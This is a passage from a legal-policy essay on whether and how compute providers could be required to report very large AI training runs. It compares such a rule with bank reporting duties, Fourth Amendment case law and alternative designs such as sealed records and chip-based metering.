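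These figures are compatible, because a small share of the reports can appear in a large share of investigations. None of them measures how many cases would have failed without the reports. The 98% conviction rate means little without the rate for similar cases that used no bank reports. Agencies usually don't track how useful suspicious-activity reports are, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, so FinCEN can't tell banks which of their suspicions were worth reporting.

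An agency that received 15 reports a year on training runs could read every one. The banking system's volume problem comes largely from its threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. Adjusted, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that this adjustment would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

A fixed compute threshold would cover less expensive training runs as computing got cheaper. If the cost of an operation halved every two years, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost an eighth as much six years after lawmakers chose that threshold. The law could require an agency to review the threshold every few years, or make the reporting duty expire unless the legislature renewed it.

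Raising a threshold cuts reports that depend on judgement by less than it cuts reports triggered by size alone. According to GAO, FinCEN estimated that doubling the thresholds for both would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious-activity reports by only 21%. A bank risks a penalty if it overlooks a criminal but usually suffers little if it reports an innocent customer, so it has good reason to report when in doubt. A compute provider that had to report "dangerous" training runs would have the same incentive.

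### When a company becomes the government's agent

Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not require them to look for it. The difference matters because the Fourth Amendment applies to a company that searches its customers' files as the government's agent.

In 2015 Google found two illegal images attached to an email in William Miller's account. Its software had compared the files' hash values, short strings of characters that work like fingerprints, with those of images its staff had already identified. Google reported the match to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the report reached the police. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. William Miller* (2020), which has nothing to do with the 1976 bank-records case of the same name, a federal appeals court held that Google had not acted for the government.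 It applied three tests:

- Google was not performing a function that belongs only to governments, since shopkeepers and insurers have long investigated crimes against their businesses.
- The government had not compelled or strongly encouraged the scan. It required Google only to report what it already knew.
- Google had not worked with officials on the scan. It wanted to keep its services from becoming a haven for abuse, and the police got involved only later.

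The court also pointed out that teachers and doctors have to report child abuse, and that this does not make them government officials.

It contrasted Google's scan with the drug and alcohol tests in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test employees after certain accidents and merely permitted other tests. The Supreme Court treated both kinds as government searches. The rules gave the government a right to the results, overrode contrary labour agreements, barred railways from bargaining the tests away and prohibited employees from refusing.

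A duty to report chip-hours would not require a search, because the provider already counts them for billing. A duty to inspect training data for signs of a dangerous model would be much closer to *Skinner*. A court could treat even optional inspections as government searches if the government cancelled contract terms that forbade them and claimed a right to the results.

The judges in *Miller* asked who was responsible for the scan, but did not have to ask who was responsible for the report, which, unlike the scan, was compelled by law. A compute customer could therefore challenge a compelled report directly, but it would still need a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information reported, and it probably has none in its chip-hours.

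#### Sending reports to a nonprofit

Congress could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by having a private organisation receive the reports. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. An NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four images without a warrant. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that NCMEC, though a nonprofit, is in substance a governmental entity. Congress had given it more than a dozen duties and up to three-quarters of its budget, and it alone could knowingly receive and examine illegal images. The analyst's search also went further than AOL's.

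A nonprofit that collected reports on AI training might therefore count as part of the government under the Fourth Amendment but not under the SCA's narrower definition. Providers could then argue that the SCA lets them send the nonprofit customer records. But Congress wrote a separate SCA exception for reports to NCMEC, which suggests it did not want to rely on that argument. A court might also treat the arrangement as a disclosure to the government if the nonprofit simply passed the records to an agency.

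#### Looking further after a report arrives

The police may generally repeat a private company's search without a warrant, but they may not go further. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Luke Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments that no employee had opened. An officer opened them without a warrant. The court vacated Wilson's conviction because the officer had learned more than Google knew, not because Google was a government agent.

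Six federal appeals courts have now split evenly on whether police need a warrant to open a file after a hash match. In *United States v. Richard Brillhart* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit joined the Fifth and Sixth in allowing police to open the file without one. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant, though the Second Circuit thought a match might well provide the probable cause to get one.

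If a provider's software flags the 20,000-chip job as suspicious and the FBI wants to examine the training data, *Wilson* strongly suggests that agents in California and the other western states would need a warrant. They would probably need one elsewhere too, because the software's flag is much weaker evidence than a hash match. The Eleventh Circuit relied on evidence that two different files have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a hash value, whereas the software that distinguished training from other work using chip readings was wrong about one time in 50. Even when that software is right, its answer reveals almost nothing about what the data contains.

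### Counting chips and judging models

Lu uses these cases to argue that a reporting law's constitutionality depends on what the provider must report. The argument has four steps:

1. Customers share usage figures with the provider in the ordinary course of business, so the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect them.
2. A duty to report those figures compels the provider to speak, but courts allow the government to compel commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.
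3. A provider that has to decide whether a model could help someone launch a cyberattack is giving an opinion, so courts may demand a much stronger justification.
4. A provider that has to open encrypted data may be conducting a search for the government, and forcing it to write the decryption software probably violates the First Amendment.

The first two steps are convincing. The test for compelled disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, and a confidential report to an agency is a different kind of speech. But it would be surprising if factual reports to the government needed more justification than warnings to consumers. The *Shultz* opinion lists tax laws that require employers, brokers and banks to report payments they make to other people, and much of the tax system would be in doubt if such reports were suspect.

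Lu counts the quantity of computing as an objective fact, which is right for chips and hours but not quite for operations. The provider in the worked example would report about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP if it assumed 40% utilisation and 8.7 × 10^25 if it assumed 56%. With a threshold of 8 × 10^25, whether it had to report would depend on which rate it assumed. A threshold based on the type of chip and the hours billed would avoid this, and the agency could estimate the operations itself.

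The third step is less certain. A bank has to judge whether a transaction is suspicious, and an online service has to judge whether an image appears to be illegal. If the need for judgement were enough to rule out a reporting duty, it would rule out both of those. Lu's concern is nevertheless more serious for AI, because a bank can compare a transaction with known patterns of money laundering, while a compute provider normally can't see the model it is supposed to judge.

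In the fourth step, the Fourth Amendment argument is stronger than the free-speech argument. *Skinner* gives a customer good grounds to argue that compulsory decryption is a government search. The idea that code is speech comes largely from cases about academics who wanted to share encryption software, and the court withdrew its opinion in the best known of them. Many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool that nobody outside the company will read seems to be the second kind.

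Lu answers that providers' encryption also expresses their public commitment to privacy, and that a government backdoor would make them contradict it. But laws often force companies to change products they have advertised, and the companies can change their advertisements. Apple disputed such an order in 2016, when a judge told it to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way in, so the courts never fully resolved the question. Lu accepts that an order about one phone would be easier to defend than a backdoor into every customer's data.

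### The case for disclosure only on demand

Someone who thinks providers should disclose information only in response to legal process could argue as follows:

1. Customers have a legitimate interest in keeping their use of computing private.
2. The size and timing of a training run are valuable trade secrets.
3. Customers will not trust a provider that routinely reports them.
4. Governments find new uses for data once they have it.
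5. Officials who have a good reason to see a customer's records can already get them.

The first premise is clearly true of individuals, but it matters less for a company with 20,000 chips. A high threshold would also leave out almost everyone whose rentals reveal anything about their private life.

Trade secrets are a better reason for caution. Even if an agency promised confidentiality, a central file on every leading developer would attract spies, and an official who left for a rival could use what they had read. A short report would limit the damage. The present law doesn't protect these secrets very well either, since the SCA lets a provider give a competitor information that it may not give the Commerce Department.

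Customers' trust matters more when they have somewhere else to go. If every American provider had to report, a customer couldn't avoid reporting by switching between them. But a foreign developer could rent abroad, and a very rich developer could build its own data centre. A duty that covered only rented chips would therefore favour companies like Meta that own their clusters. It would be fairer to make developers report, whether they rent or own their chips.

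The history of the bank reports supports the fourth premise. The regulation that the Court considered in *Shultz* required the head of another agency to request a report in writing and explain which investigation it was needed for. By March 2023, according to GAO, nine federal agencies had agreements to download FinCEN's data into their own systems. Congress and the Treasury have also required more kinds of business to file cash reports and to include more information in them. An agency can remove a limit that exists only in its regulations. A reporting law for AI should therefore put the permitted uses in the statute, so that officials would need the legislature's approval to expand them.

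The fifth premise is true of criminal investigations, but it is false when the government wants the records because it doesn't know who is training the largest models.

### The case for threshold reports

That gap is the starting point for the opposite argument:

1. Investigators can't suspect anyone over a training run they have never heard of.
2. Training a large model is usually legal, so even a run they have heard of gives them no basis for a court order or warrant.
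3. A powerful model could cause serious harm before an investigation got anywhere.
4. Only a few companies train models this large, so reporting them would intrude on very few people.

The first two premises are right about legal process, but a government has other sources. It can ask developers, read their announcements, or require them to report, as the European Union does. The premises therefore show that a government can't rely on subpoenas and warrants alone, but not that the compute provider should be the one to report.

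A report would help with fast-moving harm only if it arrived early, someone read it and the law let that person act. Under the 15-day deadline in the 2024 Commerce proposal, an agency could have learned about a 90-day rental with 75 days still to run, but it would have known little about what the model could do. Lu points out that the easiest figures to report may not be the ones that best track danger, and a small model can be dangerous too. If a provider learns that someone is about to use a model to kill people, the SCA's emergency exception already lets it call the authorities.

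The agency would still learn from an early report whom to ask. It could question the developer about safety tests and security during training, instead of finding out about the model the day it is released.

How many companies would have to report depends on the threshold lawmakers choose. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover a small group today. One near the November export rule's 758 H100s would cover many more, including companies nobody considers frontier developers. Because so few companies pass a high threshold, removing their names from the reports would do little to hide their identities.

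Together, the two arguments favour a short report about a few very large customers, giving each one's name, chips and dates. They do not justify routinely sending the government payment details and login records. An agency that read the report and had a reason to see those records could seek them through legal process.

### Designs in between

#### The developer reports and the provider confirms

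The developer could file the report and consent to the provider confirming the chips and hours, which would satisfy the SCA.

Suppose the example customer declared a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that would account for only about a third of its chip-hours. The agency could ask how the customer used the rest, and there might be a good explanation, such as running finished models for users. The check would not reveal a developer that never filed. Catching one would require providers to see proof of filing before starting a very large job, as BSA suggested for foreign customers. A developer could still evade that requirement by splitting the work among several providers.

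#### Totals without names

The regional usage totals that Heim and Egan proposed would leave out customers' names, but they can still reveal how much a particular customer used. Suppose a provider reports that its three customers in a region used a total of 24,000 chips. If one of them used 3,000 and knows that another used about 1,000, it can work out that the third used about 20,000.

Statistical offices often withhold a total if it covers too few companies or if one company dominates it. That rule would protect the 20,000-chip customer, but the agency would learn least about the places where one developer was doing most of the training. Totals are therefore better for tracking trends than for finding large training runs.

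#### Sealed records

A provider could send its report to a custodian that may open it only when a court allows. Congress designed a looser version of this for company ownership in the Corporate Transparency Act. As GAO describes the Act, certain companies report their owners to FinCEN, which may share the information with law enforcement after a lawful and proper request. FinCEN can read the reports itself, so they aren't really sealed.

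A sealed report would survive even if the provider went bankrupt or deleted its own copy. The custodian could also publish the number of reports it held, so that lawmakers would know whether five companies or 500 were passing the threshold. But officials would still need a reason to open a particular report, so sealed reports would not help them discover a run nobody had heard of. If the custodian were a government agency, sending it a customer's records might violate the SCA, whether or not anyone opened them.

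The provider could avoid most of that risk by keeping the records itself and sending the agency only a hash of them. The agency couldn't read the records from the hash, but if it later obtained them with a court order, it could recalculate the hash to check that nobody had altered them. The provider would have to add a long random number to the records before hashing them. Otherwise an official could guess their contents, such as a particular developer, 20,000 chips and 90 days, and test each guess against the hash. A single hash covering all customers' records would also avoid revealing that any one customer had a file.

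This would work well alongside a duty to retain records, because it would make the records harder to falsify later, though it could not prove that they were true when the provider made them.

#### Letting the chips do the counting

Lu also suggests that chips could measure how much computing a customer used and report only what a regulator needs to know. In the worked example, a reliable measurement could show whether the run passed 10^26 FLOP, which the billing records cannot. It would not expose the customer's code or data. Someone would still have to combine the results from all 20,000 chips and check that the customer had not tampered with them. Lawmakers would also have to decide who received the answer and what the recipients could do with it.
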